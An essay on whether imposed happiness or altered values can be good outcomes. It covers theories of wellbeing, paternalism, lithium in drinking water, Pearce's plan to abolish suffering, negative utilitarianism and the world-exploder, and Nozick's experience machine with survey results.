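# Whether imposed happiness or altered human values can be a good outcome

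## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Imposed happiness is lasting good feeling, or the removal of suffering, produced in people who have not consented to it. Altered values are changes in what people care about for its own sake, not only in what they believe or how they feel. Philosophers and novelists have long argued over whether either could be a good outcome, and whether that would justify producing it.

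Suppose chemists discover a substance that makes whoever drinks it permanently content, has no side effects and does not cloud the mind. A government puts it into the water supply without asking people whether they want this, and within a month everyone in the country is content.

Someone may dislike this story for several reasons, so it helps to separate three questions. Is a whole country of contented people a good outcome? Is it good for the people in it? Is it permissible for anyone to bring it about?

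The effect of imposed happiness on people's own lives is easy to confuse with the power it gives a government. Corjescu, in *The Happy State* (2021), imagines a government that gives its citizens free housing, a pill that feeds them and a pill that keeps them happy day and night, and he asks whether this would be "both good and desirable". He worries that people who always feel content may lose any motive to improve themselves, and that they may also lose the ability to criticise their rulers, like the citizens dosed with the drug soma in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. The first worry is about how well the pill-takers' own lives go, while the second is about what a government could do with such a pill and would remain even if the pill were entirely good for every citizen.

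### Why one answer does not settle the others

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry uses a painting to distinguish "good" from "good for". The serenity of a Vermeer is a kind of goodness, but it isn't good for the painting. Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person living it, so it concerns what is good for someone. If one of the water drinkers is an unpunished murderer, his contentment may well be good for him, but someone who thinks people should get what they deserve will still think it makes the world no better. Moving from "good for everyone in it" to "good" therefore requires a further premise, usually welfarism, the view that wellbeing is the only value.

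G. E. Moore would have rejected the distinction between "good" and "good for someone". He argued in 1903 that to call pleasure good for me can only mean that the pleasure is good or that my having it is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Moore assumes what he sets out to prove, that "good" is the only notion anyone needs for judging value.

Whether an outcome is good is also a separate question from whether it is permissible to bring it about. Act-utilitarians, who hold that the right act is whichever one produces the most wellbeing overall, can infer what is permitted directly from how good the outcomes are, but anyone who believes that people have rights against being benefited by force cannot. A theory of wellbeing does not by itself determine what is permitted. Someone could hold a very demanding view of what makes a life good and still forbid all interference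 with people who live badly, which on some readings is close to John Stuart Mill's position.

The gap is just as wide for someone who starts from a no. If no government were involved and the agent seeped into the reservoirs from the rock, nobody would have wronged anybody, but we could still ask whether people were better off and whether the world was better. A person who thought the government's act outrageous might answer yes to both, and might even oppose a plan to filter the agent out.

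Some philosophers count autonomy, which is governing one's own life by one's own values and judgement, among the things that make a life go well. On their view, imposed contentment is less good for a person than the same feeling freely chosen. This connects the question of how her contentment came about to the question of how good it is for her, but it relies on a claim about wellbeing that needs its own defence.

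### Mood and values, chosen and imposed

The water supply example is unusual, but the same issues arise in ordinary life. We can sort the cases by whether the change is to a person's mood or to her values, and by whether she chose it.

| | Chosen | Imposed |
|---|---|---|
| **Mood** | A depressed woman asks her doctor for an antidepressant | A hospital treats a severely depressed man against his will |
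| **Values** | An adult studies a religion, is persuaded and converts | A prison camp drills its inmates until they care about the cause |

Many changes that look like changes in values are changes in belief. A donor who switches charities because she learns that hers wastes money still cares about helping the poor. Her values would have changed if she had stopped caring about them.

As described, the water-supply case belongs with the hospital patient, but it might not stay there. Corjescu borrows David Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions. If that is right, and a contented person's passions are permanently at rest, it is hard to see what would move her to change her circumstances. A drug that at first only lifted her mood might eventually change what she strives for. The line between what is chosen and what is imposed is also unclear. Parents give children most of their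 first values without anything like consent, and few people call that indoctrination.

### Three theories of what makes a life go well

Whether the contented drinkers are better off depends on what wellbeing is. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three families. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) cites Derek Parfit's 1984 work for this division.

Hedonism is the view that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go well. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their duration and intensity, which has the odd implication that a barely sentient oyster with very mild pleasure would, if it lived long enough, have a better life than a fulfilled human who died at eighty. Mill tried to avoid this by adding quality, so that higher pleasures such as reading Shakespeare outrank any amount of basic animal pleasure. A hedonist like Bentham would consider the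 water-supply case very good for almost everyone, since the contentment lasts for life and neither its chemical cause nor the lack of consent reduces its value. Mill's followers would first ask whether the drinkers still enjoy the higher pleasures or feel only a constant contentment.

Desire theory is the view that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. A desire is fulfilled when the thing desired happens, whatever the person feels about it. Someone who wants to write a novel therefore gains nothing by seeming to write one in Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives a person any experiences they like while they float in a tank. Parfit's addict is a problem for simple versions of the theory. He takes a free, always available drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for itself every morning. Each day he fulfils another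 desire, yet it seems absurd to say that the addiction improves his life. Some desire theorists respond by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole. This response does not resolve the case of an orphan raised in a monastery, who prefers to remain a monk because he has no conception of life as a cook or a gardener. Other desire theorists therefore count only the desires a person would have if fully informed.

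On a desire theory, the agent in the water benefits people who wanted to be content, or who can get other things they want more easily when they are content. It may harm a widow who wants to grieve. If it also makes people want the contented life they now have, whether it benefits them depends on whether those new desires count. This is the problem of conflicting values over time.

An objective-list theory holds that several things, such as knowledge and friendship, make a life go well whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Critics call this élitist, and some defenders respond by adopting a hybrid theory, in which the listed goods benefit a person only when she also enjoys or wants them. For a list theorist, contentment is at most one item, so the water-supply case is good for people only if they go on learning, keeping their friends and doing whatever else the list contains. If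 autonomy is on the list, the government has made them worse off by taking it away, even though they feel better.

Wireheading means producing pleasure by stimulating the brain directly, without any connection to the rest of the person's life. It is the simplest test of hedonism. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would press a lever repeatedly to send an electric current to certain regions of their brains. Larry Niven used the idea in his 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy*, and the addicts in his stories usually die from self-neglect. The stories also include a device that stimulates a stranger's pleasure centre from a distance, and people in that world regard using it without consent as a violation.

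The water drinkers still eat, work and see their friends, so an objection to wireheading based on neglect does not apply to them. But their contentment, like the wirehead's pleasure, no longer depends on how anything in their lives is going, and an objection based on that loss of connection applies to both.

### Interfering with people for their own good

Paternalism is interfering with people against their will for their own good. The water-supply case may not fit this definition, because the drinkers have not refused anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry requires that the interference happen without the person's consent, which covers someone who is unaware of it. But it also requires an interference with liberty or autonomy, and the agent takes no option away from anybody. *Internal and External Paternalism* gives a wider definition, which includes interfering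 with a person's decision-making and acting with indifference to his values. Permanent contentment would surely affect what people decide, so the government has acted paternalistically on this definition.

Paternalism is soft if the choice it overrides was uninformed or not voluntary, and hard if the choice was informed and free. Mill's example is a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him in time, a soft paternalist will hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger, and will let him go if he does and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist may still stop him. *Paternalism* (Arneson 1998) describes the soft position as the doctrine that a person's choices may be restricted only if they are not substantially voluntary.

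A soft paternalist could perhaps defend giving the agent to someone too depressed to decide anything, until she could decide. This defense does not cover a whole country, because most people who are sometimes unhappy can still decide for themselves, and the agent never wears off, so they could not reconsider. Anyone who defends the water-supply case as a benefit to the drinkers therefore has to defend hard paternalism.

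The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a weak paternalist, who interferes only with the means people choose to their own ends, from a strong paternalist, who also stops people from pursuing ends that the paternalist considers mistaken or irrational. Altering people's values goes further than either. A motorcyclist whom the law forces to wear a helmet can still prefer to ride without one, but altering his values would remove that preference.

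Autonomy can suffer in either way. A lie about which road leads to the hospital makes it harder for a person to act on her values but leaves the values alone. A lie about what is worth caring about does deeper damage because it impairs her reflection on how to live. Lies meant to affect only mood are harder to classify. A doctor who tells a dying patient that he is well may want only to spare him depression, not to steer his choices, and philosophers disagree about whether such a lie reduces his autonomy or wrongs him in some other way. The agent in the water raises the same difficulty without a lie, provided the government admits to it when asked.

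### A real proposal about drinking water

Nobody has an agent that makes people permanently content, but researchers have seriously discussed adding lithium, a mood-stabilising drug, to drinking water to prevent suicide. *Adding Lithium to Drinking Water for Suicide Prevention* (Ng, Sjöstrand and Eyal, 2019) examines the ethics, and *Lithium in Drinking Water as a Public Policy for Suicide Prevention* (Araya, Martínez and Barros, 2022) calls for a public debate and for controlled trials in willing communities.

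Lithium occurs naturally in water, and the idea comes from comparisons between places. A 1990 study of 27 Texas counties found about 8.7 suicides a year per 100,000 people where lithium levels were highest and 14.2 where they were lowest. A 2025 review, *History of Suicide Prevention with Lithium Treatment*, counted 27 studies with usable data, of which 13 found less suicide where there was more lithium, 8 found a partial link and 6 found none. Comparisons between places cannot show that the individuals who drank more lithium were less likely to die by suicide. *Lithium in Drinking Water and Incidence of Suicide*, by Knudsen and colleagues, used individual records for 3.7 million Danish adults over 22 years and found no protective effect at levels below 31 micrograms per litre. *Association Between Natural Lithium Exposure and Suicide Rate*, by Gonçalves, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), measured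 lithium in the urine of 311 people from three Portuguese regions whose suicide risk differs about sixfold, and found no significant difference between the regions.

The doses are also tiny. Two litres of average Danish water contain about 23 micrograms of lithium, several thousand times less than a psychiatric patient takes in a day. Higher levels might have an effect, but they might also do harm. In an Andean community with lithium-rich water, researchers linked higher lithium in mothers' blood to smaller newborns. The agent in the thought experiment is assumed to work and to be harmless, but neither has been established for lithium in water.

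Even if both were, the question of permission would still be open, and the proposal shows how people try to answer it. Araya and colleagues report an argument from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, that suicides, especially among people with psychiatric disorders, do not result from autonomous or rational decisions. This soft paternalist argument has some force for the people at risk. But most people who would drink the water, including children, are at low risk, and they would take a psychotropic drug mainly to benefit others. A prescription would reach fewer people, and each of them could refuse it.

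Araya and colleagues accept that not every individual can consent to what goes into a shared water supply, and propose local democratic decisions instead. Holding a vote is much better than acting in secret, but people who lose the vote still have to drink the water.

### The positions in dispute

There are five positions on these questions. Some people hold that happiness is good however it comes about, so neither a chemical cause nor a lack of consent makes it worth less to the person who feels it. Others reply that a good life needs more than happiness, such as real achievement or contact with reality, which the contented drinkers may lack. A third group objects to the imposition itself, even if the drinkers are better off. Advocates of compulsory moral improvement argue that when people's motives endanger everyone, changing those motives may be justified whether or not each person agrees.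 A fifth group wants humanity to keep its present values, even if creatures with other values would be happier or kinder.

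## The case that happiness is good however it is produced

Two women wake up with equally painful headaches. One drank too much wine the night before, and a falling branch hit the other. We may feel sorrier for the woman the branch hit, but curing their headaches with aspirin would do both women the same amount of good. The aspirin would help them just as much if a housemate had stirred it into their coffee without asking.

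People who think that happiness is good however it comes about generalise from cases like this. Their argument has four steps:

1. Suffering is bad for whoever feels it.
2. How bad it is depends on how it feels, not on what caused it.
3. Removing it does the sufferer just as much good whether or not she agreed to the removal.
4. So, other things equal, a world without suffering is better than a world with it.

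Almost nobody denies that suffering is bad for the sufferer. The further claim that its cause makes no difference to how bad it is relies on the idea of intrinsic value. *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, an essay defending a hedonist account of morality, defines a thing's intrinsic goodness as the value it has solely because of its internal properties, apart from anything it helps to bring about. If a branch causes a headache, the way the headache feels is internal to it, but the branch is not. So if the badness of pain is intrinsic in this sense, the branch cannot change it.

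A critic could reply that some feelings are good or bad partly because of what they respond to. A widow's grief hurts, but she may think it is the right response to her husband's death and not want a drug that lifts it. A hedonist would answer that her grief is as bad for her as any other pain of the same intensity. On the hedonist's view, if grief also brings her closer to her children, that is good only because of how it makes her or somebody else feel.

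The hedonist's claim that happiness is good even without consent does not imply that imposing it is permissible. A doctor who gives morphine to a man who has refused it may well wrong him, but the morphine still stops his pain. If the injection makes him furious, the hedonist counts his fury as further suffering.

Most of the disagreement is about the words "other things equal". An objective-list theorist who thinks pain is bad can accept all four steps and still object to the agent in the water supply. She thinks other things are not equal there, because the drinkers may lose achievement or autonomy along with their suffering. A hedonist thinks that only pleasure and pain affect how well a person's own life goes, so the drinkers have nothing else to lose. This further claim, rather than the four steps, makes the water-supply case look so good.

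### Bentham's list and Smart's electrodes

Bentham defended hedonism in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). His fourth chapter lists seven things to measure in a pleasure or pain: how intense it is, how long it lasts, how certain it is, how soon it will come, whether more of the same is likely to follow, whether the opposite is likely to follow, and how many people it affects. Neither the source of the pleasure nor anyone's consent to it is on the list. Bentham held that even when a spiteful man enjoys the thought of his enemy's pain, his enjoyment is good in itself and bad only because of what it leads to.

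The agent in the water does very well on this list because the contentment it produces is certain, lasts for life and reaches everybody. Bentham could object only to its consequences.

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), the Australian utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart took up Olds and Milner's experiments on rats and imagined people living the same way. Machines do nearly all the work, medicine has dealt with disease, and people spend their free hours at a switch, sending current into their own brains. Utilitarians often complain that bodily pleasures lead to no further pleasure, but Smart saw that this might not apply here, because the electrodes could be harmless and the pleasure could continue indefinitely. He still recoiled from the picture and wanted to say that human beings were made for higher things, although he believed that they evolved and were not made for anything.

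Smart responded by distinguishing being contented from being happy. Both words describe the electrode operator, but calling him happy also expresses a favourable attitude to his state, including some willingness to be in it oneself. Most of us do not want to be electrode operators, so we call him contented but hesitate to call him happy.

Smart's position accepts more of the case than it first appears to, because he did not deny that the operator enjoys himself or that this enjoyment has value. If "happy" partly expresses the speaker's attitude, a generation that liked the idea of the switch could call the operator happy without getting any fact about him wrong. Bentham's followers would add that our distaste does not make the operator's life any worse.

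### Pearce's plan to abolish suffering

The most ambitious modern version of this position comes from the British philosopher David Pearce. *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce, 1995) proposed using genetic engineering and other technology to end suffering in all sentient life, and predicted that this would happen over roughly the next thousand years.

Pearce starts from the hedonic set point, the level of mood to which a person tends to return after good or bad events. Lottery winners and newlyweds are delighted for a while and then feel much as they did before. Pearce thinks that feedback mechanisms in the brain pull mood back down, and that natural selection favoured them because discontented animals left more offspring. If he is right, most people would sometimes be bored or depressed even in the Garden of Eden. He concludes that better circumstances cannot make people lastingly happy,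 and that the set point has to be raised.

Pearce would begin with drugs. In the early 1950s, many patients at an American tuberculosis sanatorium became exceptionally happy after a few weeks on a drug called iproniazid. Pearce stresses that most of them had not been depressed before and that they did not need ever larger doses. He wants people to use similar slow-acting drugs until parents can choose genes that give their children a high happiness set point from birth. The main target is the mesolimbic dopamine system, a reward pathway in the brain that, by his count, starts from only 30,000 to 40,000 nerve cells. He would multiply those cells, weaken the signals that inhibit them and strengthen the brain's serotonin system. He would first aim for a hundredfold increase in the capacity for wellbeing.

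The plan also covers animals. BLTC Research's *The Hedonistic Imperative*, the current summary of the manifesto, gives the final goal as a world in which no experience falls below "hedonic zero", the point where an experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

All of this is speculative, and Pearce admitted that some of his neuroscience was "simplistic to the point of parody". *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, an essay defending the plan, acknowledges that some researchers connect dopamine mainly with wanting things and the brain's natural opioids with enjoying them. If they are right, people with many more dopamine cells might chase things harder without enjoying them more, much like Parfit's addict. Pearce also suggests raising opioid activity as another route to bliss, so this is a problem for one part of the design and not for the goal.

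### How this differs from wireheading

Pearce wants people to feel very good when things go badly and even better when things go well. They would still be happy *about* things, such as a piece of music or a friend's recovery. He does not want them to live like a rat with an electrode in the right part of its brain, which may press a lever up to 10,000 times an hour and feels pleasure whether or not it has eaten or another rat is nearby. More dopamine also tends to make animals explore more and find more activities rewarding, so he expects our happy descendants to be busier than we are.

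The people who drink the agent in the water are permanently content at a single level, so Corjescu's worry about their motives has some force. Pearce's gradients of happiness are meant to avoid that problem.

It is less clear that a hedonist has any reason to prefer gradients of bliss for their own sake. Pearce calls wireheading a legitimate choice for those who want it, and says that if endless bliss were the only aim, the wireheaded rat would already show how to achieve it. He aims at something else because, he says, most of us are "intellectually quite snobbish" and want to be happy for good reasons. A desire theorist could use this argument more easily than a hedonist, since it appeals to what people want. If robots could keep everyone fed and safe, a strict hedonist would have to say that constant maximum bliss is better than bliss that varies.

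### Whether pain is too useful to remove

Pain makes people take their hands off hot stoves. Power's 2006 magazine article *The End of Suffering* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gives this example and says that if we removed the pain, we might need some other system to make us pull the hand back quickly.

Pearce answers that pain is useful because it differs from the alternatives, not because it is unpleasant. Suppose a woman's feelings range from −5 when she burns her hand to +5 when she falls in love. If 10 is added to every feeling, the range becomes 5 to 15. The burn is still the worst thing on the scale, so she still has a reason to move her hand. More generally, if she always picks the option *x* with the highest value *u*(*x*), changing every value to *u*(*x*) + *c*, for any constant *c*, does not change her choice, because the gaps between the options stay the same.

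The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that a drop from 15 to 5 would feel as urgent as a drop from 5 to −5. James, in *Why Bugs are Probably Conscious*, doubts that we can replace the felt badness of pain with something more pleasant and still keep the protection that pain gives. Casser raises a deeper problem in *The Function of Pain*, arguing that the biological function of pain is not to inform at all, because the nervous system turns pain up and down in ways that keep it from being mainly a source of information about damage. If Casser is right, Pearce's gradients would have to carry the same information and also do whatever else pain does, which might include making someone rest an injured leg she would rather walk on. The injuries of people born with little capacity for pain suggest that any substitute would have to be very good.

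Pearce therefore answers, in principle, the objection that pain is useful, because pleasant feelings could guide a mind effectively instead. But he has not shown that anyone could turn a human brain into such a mind. Bostrom is sympathetic but advises waiting until we have the wisdom to do it properly.

Bruce Charlton, a psychiatrist whom Power also interviewed, worries instead that a perfectly happy society would probably lose to a society of driven people who put off happiness for the sake of wealth or status. Pearce replies that very happy people are hard to dominate, and mentions low-ranking rats that stopped giving way to others after receiving Prozac. Charlton grants that happy people can be driven, but he still expects that a society would win if it kept its citizens slightly less happy and more willing to sacrifice themselves for the nation. If he is right, universal happiness might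 not last, but that would not make it any less good while it lasted.

### What Pearce says about compulsion

In HedWeb's *Objections*, a set of replies on his website, Pearce recommends abolishing all *involuntary* suffering and predicts that *all* suffering will disappear. He thinks our descendants will no more choose misery than we would choose surgery without an anaesthetic, so nobody will need to force them.

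The prediction could be wrong. Power cites a poll for the BBC in which 72% of people said they would not take a legal drug that made them happy, even if it had no side effects. Yet 81% of them wanted the government to aim for the greatest happiness rather than the greatest wealth. If many people kept refusing, Pearce would have to either accept some suffering or override their refusal.

Pearce notes that we give foul-tasting medicine to unwilling children and inject struggling animals before surgery because they do not understand their own interests. A far more intelligent species might think the same of adult humans. He says libertarians must presumably hold that we should still be allowed to go on hurting ourselves. He concedes that this is hard to reconcile with utilitarianism, since a few unpleasant minutes count for little against an eternity of bliss. He replies that even a hint of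 compulsion distresses most people and turns them against the project, so a utilitarian who called for it would defeat her own purpose.

This is a good reason not to advocate compulsion in public, but a much weaker one against practising it in secret. If a government added the agent to the water without telling anyone, people would not be upset beforehand because they would not know, and afterwards the agent would keep them content.

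Elsewhere Pearce sounds less libertarian. The manifesto suggests that later generations may outlaw as cruel the deliberate re-creation of today's ordinary states of mind. Another version of the summary from BLTC Research calls for gene therapies to be "on offer" to people already alive, and for a new conception of mental health "to mandate their use". The two phrases seem incompatible unless "mandate" means only "justify".

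Most of the creatures that the plan would change cannot consent, because they are animals or have not yet been born. A girl whose parents chose a high set point for her happiness before she was born has had happiness imposed on her, though few people would say she was forced. *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering* answers the charge of coercion by asking whether anyone may compel others to suffer once suffering is optional. The question is fair for embryos, since parents who leave a child's temperament to chance do not have her consent either. But it does not justify overriding an adult who understands the offer and declines it.

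### Ending suffering by ending life

The hedonist argument concludes that a world without suffering is better, other things equal. A world with nobody in it contains no suffering.

This matters especially for Pearce, because he is a negative utilitarian. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) examines a strong form of negative utilitarianism, in which the only rule is to minimise suffering and happiness has no moral weight. In 1958 R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. Anyone the ruler spared would suffer at least a little before dying of something else, so a negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to use the weapon. Smart took this to show that the theory is wrong. Philosophers call such a ruler the benevolent world-exploder. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had raised much the same problem in 1955,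 as an objection to his own view.

A negative utilitarian must rank the agent in the water supply equal to the weapon if the agent prevents all suffering, and must prefer the weapon if even one of the contented people who drink the water will ever suffer slightly.

In *Why?*, the second chapter of HedWeb's manifesto, Pearce accepts that negative utilitarianism would oblige us to end the world if this were the only way to end suffering. He thinks the view comes from compassion, not a death wish, because no amount of happiness could justify Auschwitz. He also believes that biotechnology offers another way to end suffering, which ordinary utilitarians can support because it produces so much happiness.

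But the strong version of the theory favours destruction if it leaves the least suffering, even if it is not the only way to end suffering. A painless explosion today would prevent a thousand years of misery that Pearce's programme would allow while it was getting under way. To prefer the programme, a negative utilitarian has to argue that a real attempt at destruction would probably go wrong. Perhaps it would, since if only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering with nobody left to help them, and even if all sentient life on Earth died, creatures that suffer could evolve again.

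### Knutsson's reply

Traditional utilitarians count happiness as well as suffering, and many of them have treated the world-exploder as a reason to prefer their own theory. J. J. C. Smart wrote in 1989 that a classical utilitarian could become a world-exploder only by believing that sentient beings are, inevitably or for the most part, more miserable than happy. Knutsson thinks this is a mistake, because a traditional utilitarian must also compare the people who exist with those who could replace them. With some invented numbers:

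| | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alone | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Kill everyone painlessly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill everyone painlessly and create a larger population | 300 | 150 | 150 |

A negative utilitarian must choose to kill everyone and stop there, while a traditional utilitarian must choose to kill everyone and create the larger population, even though this nearly quadruples the suffering. Neither may leave everyone alone. Traditional utilitarianism also implies that it would be right to kill the inhabitants of a paradise where nobody ever suffers, if slightly happier beings could replace them.

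The simple case without replacement may also be a problem for traditional utilitarians. Knutsson cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged laying hens −8 and −7, and one of them gave fish −7. Knutsson says these are only judgment calls, but they make it harder for anyone who counts animals to assume that the world's total wellbeing is positive.

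Both sides can defend themselves in the same three ways. First, they can say that killing everyone would not be so terrible in the cases where their theory requires it. Knutsson thinks negative utilitarians do better with this defence, because killing to prevent suffering, as when a vet puts down an injured animal, is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, and killing to make room for someone happier is not. Second, they can say that the case will never arise in practice. Knutsson finds considerations favouring each side, but no clear winner. Third, they can say that a sensible utilitarian would train herself never to contemplate mass killing. This does not help either theory much, because under both the killing would still be right whenever it had the best results.

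Knutsson's reply succeeds against the opponents he has in mind, who reject negative utilitarianism because it could require killing everyone but accept traditional act-utilitarianism, which has the same problem. But it does nothing to persuade people who think killing everyone would be wrong in all these cases, and who can reasonably reject both theories.

It also does not answer a different objection, which involves no killing. If nobody had ever existed, a negative utilitarian would have to say that the empty universe was no worse than one full of delighted people, and better than one in which those people had occasional minor illnesses. Traditional utilitarianism does not imply this. Knutsson mostly sets this question about value aside, but he does answer it by claiming that there are no positive experiences at all. When he examines his own best moments, including major accomplishments,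 he finds mainly relief. Many people will not find this true of their own lives. If he is right, the case for imposed happiness becomes a case for imposed relief, since there is no happiness above zero to impose.

According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson’s “Against Negative Utilitarianism”*, Johan Gustafsson accepts that many of the usual objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts for classical utilitarianism, and has looked for new ones that do not. The Center claims that classical utilitarianism faces similar counterexamples, and worse ones. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) replaces negative utilitarianism's hedonistic theory of value with one about needs, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life.

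A hedonist has a simpler reply. She can hold that only feelings make a life go well without holding that we should maximise total good feeling, whoever has it. If she counts only the effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we do, then killing them to make room for happier successors is bad for everyone who counts, because they lose the pleasures they would have had. The agent in the water would still be good for them. This view has its own problems, such as explaining what is wrong with creating a child who will be miserable, but it distinguishes making people happy from replacing them with happy people.

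### Why many hedonists still oppose force

Hedonism ranks lives by how they feel, and with some further assumptions it ranks whole outcomes, but it does not settle how anyone should act. A hedonist who is also an act-utilitarian will support imposing happiness whenever it has the best results, but she may think it almost never does. People fear and resent being drugged. Some will resist, and officials will cause more misery by overcoming their resistance. Officials can also make mistakes, or later use the same power for worse purposes. Pearce has such reasons in mind when he says that abolitionists may call themselves "fanatical libertarians on solid utilitarian grounds".

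Critics of the plan to end all suffering often combine objections that a hedonist can use with others that she cannot. Renstrom (2018), in *It's the end of the world as we know it and we feel fantastic*, objects that the plan would cost trillions and that only the wealthy would get the treatments. A hedonist can take both points seriously, because the money could relieve suffering elsewhere and unequal access could cause resentment. Renstrom also objects that scientists and a technological elite have no right to modify sentient creatures. An act-utilitarian hedonist can't give this objection any weight in itself, although she can count the distress of people who believe it.

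The original water-supply case has no side effects. If the government also acts in secret, never makes a mistake and never abuses its power, then no objection based on misery remains, and an act-utilitarian hedonist has to say that the government should go ahead. A hedonist about wellbeing who believes that people have rights against being benefited by force can still object, but not on the grounds that force makes people unhappy.

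## The case that a good life needs more than happiness

A hedonist approves of the agent in the water because she thinks the drinkers have nothing to lose except feelings. The American philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known argument against this view.

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined a tank in which neuropsychologists stimulate a woman's brain so that she thinks she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and while inside, she does not know she is in a tank. Everyone else can plug in too, so she does not need to stay out for their sake. In his 1989 version, friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and the choice is for life.

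Nozick expected us to refuse. His original passage is only four paragraphs long, and Feldman, in *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011), wonders whether it works like an inkblot test, since different readers find different arguments in it. The most persuasive version goes like this:

1. If only experiences made a life go well, a lifetime of wonderful experiences on the machine would be better than an ordinary life.
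2. Most people who consider the offer judge that it would not be better.
3. The best explanation of their judgement is that something besides experience matters to them.
4. The best explanation of its mattering to them is that it really does make a life go better.
5. So hedonism is false.

In 1974 Nozick claimed only that something besides happiness matters to us. By 1989 he also held that a connection to reality is valuable whether or not we want it, and that we want it because it is valuable.

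He gave three reasons for refusing. First, we want to do certain things, such as write the novel, and not just have the experience of doing them. Second, we want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought the question of whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind has no answer. Third, the machine limits us to a world that people have made, while many of us want to stay open to something deeper. He thought this last reason explained why people argue so fiercely about psychedelic drugs, which some regard as small experience machines and others as a way to reach something deeper.

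Nozick's 1989 discussion also includes a case without a tank. A man is proud of his art and happy with his family, but he never finds out that critics snicker at his work, his partner is having affairs and his children detest him. Few of us would wish this life on our own children, however good it feels. The man wants his children to actually love him, and he is happy because he thinks they do.

### Machines that change the person or the world

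If people refuse the experience machine because they want to be a certain sort of person, Nozick suggested, they could first use a *transformation machine*, which makes them the sort of person they would like to be but keeps their identity intact. He thought nobody would become brave and kind this way and then plug into the experience machine. He concluded that we care about more than our experiences and our characters. Perhaps we also want to make a difference to the world, so he added a *result machine*, which produces in the world any result that its user would have produced.

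He objected that all three machines live our lives for us. He suggested that we want to live them ourselves, in contact with reality.

The transformation machine can alter values as well as talents. A woman who wishes she cared less about money could use it to stop caring. She would be choosing her later values in light of her present ones, which makes her case very different from one in which a government chooses the settings for her. In a footnote to the 1974 passage, Nozick considered whether even voluntary use is cheating. He replied that a single use would still leave people with plenty to strive for, and that they would have earned their new starting point no less than they earned their genes and upbringing. He worried more about unlimited use, since people who could always transform themselves to fit the task would have no limits left to struggle against.

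This reply helps anyone who wants to defend altered values as a good outcome. A person whom a machine has made kind really is kind and really helps people. If something is missing, it is her own part in becoming kind, but most of us had little part in becoming kind either.

The result machine is a weaker objection than Nozick seems to have thought. Suppose the machine produces a vaccine today that a scientist would have spent thirty years developing. She may feel that she has lost her life's work, but the patients would be right to prefer the machine, and she would be selfish to refuse it. Achievement may be part of a good life for the achiever and still not justify the harm to everybody else.

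### What people choose in surveys

Nozick assumed that people would refuse the machine. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, suspected that those who refuse may just be attached to the life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. To test this, he reversed the case. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a stranger tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program and asks whether you want to be unplugged. De Brigard gave versions of this story to three groups of 24 students. One group was told nothing about their real lives, another that they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and the third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

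In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers gave one group of first-year students Nozick's scenario and another group a new one, in which a stranger called Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. The students had to ignore the effects on his family, assume that the machine works perfectly, and say what would be best for Boris himself.

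In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) gave people recruited online an altered version of this case, in which Boris will be equally happy whichever life he chooses.

| The choice | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine or stay in reality | 79 | 16% |
| Stay in the machine or wake up in prison | 24 | 87% |
| Stay in the machine or wake up to an unknown life | 24 | 46% |
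| Stay in the machine or wake up rich in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, happier in the machine | 77 | 55% |
| Boris, equally happy in both | 81 | 10% |

(Rowland gives 82 as the number of students who judged the first Boris case. The figure of 77 comes from Weijers's own notes.)

The 87% in the prison case is weak evidence about status quo bias, because a hedonist and someone who values reality might both prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell. The other two groups are more informative. If contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick supposed, we would expect many more than half of them to leave. But as Rowland points out, the machine is now the status quo, so any bias favours staying. About half would still leave the only life they had ever known, which might even suggest that they value reality a good deal.

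Weijers's comparison avoids this difficulty. In a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), he divided the difference of about 40 percentage points between Nozick's case and Boris's into three parts. Removing irrelevant features of the story accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and the fifty-fifty split for another 12. Many of the original refusals were also poor evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that about a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that the story rules out, such as a worry that the machine would malfunction. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr found that philosophers did no better, with such failures of imagination in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople.

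Some of the attachment to reality turns out to be attachment to particular people. In Weijers's 2018 surveys 42% of 140 Americans thought they should accept a place in a private machine. When he told another 101 people that all their friends and family had already entered machines of their own, 68% thought they should accept. Weijers regards these results as bad news for Nozick's argument. I̶t̶

 is less clear that they help the hedonist. The private machine already supplies improved versions of everyone the user loves, so someone who stays out because her real family is outside cares about more than how her family life feels.

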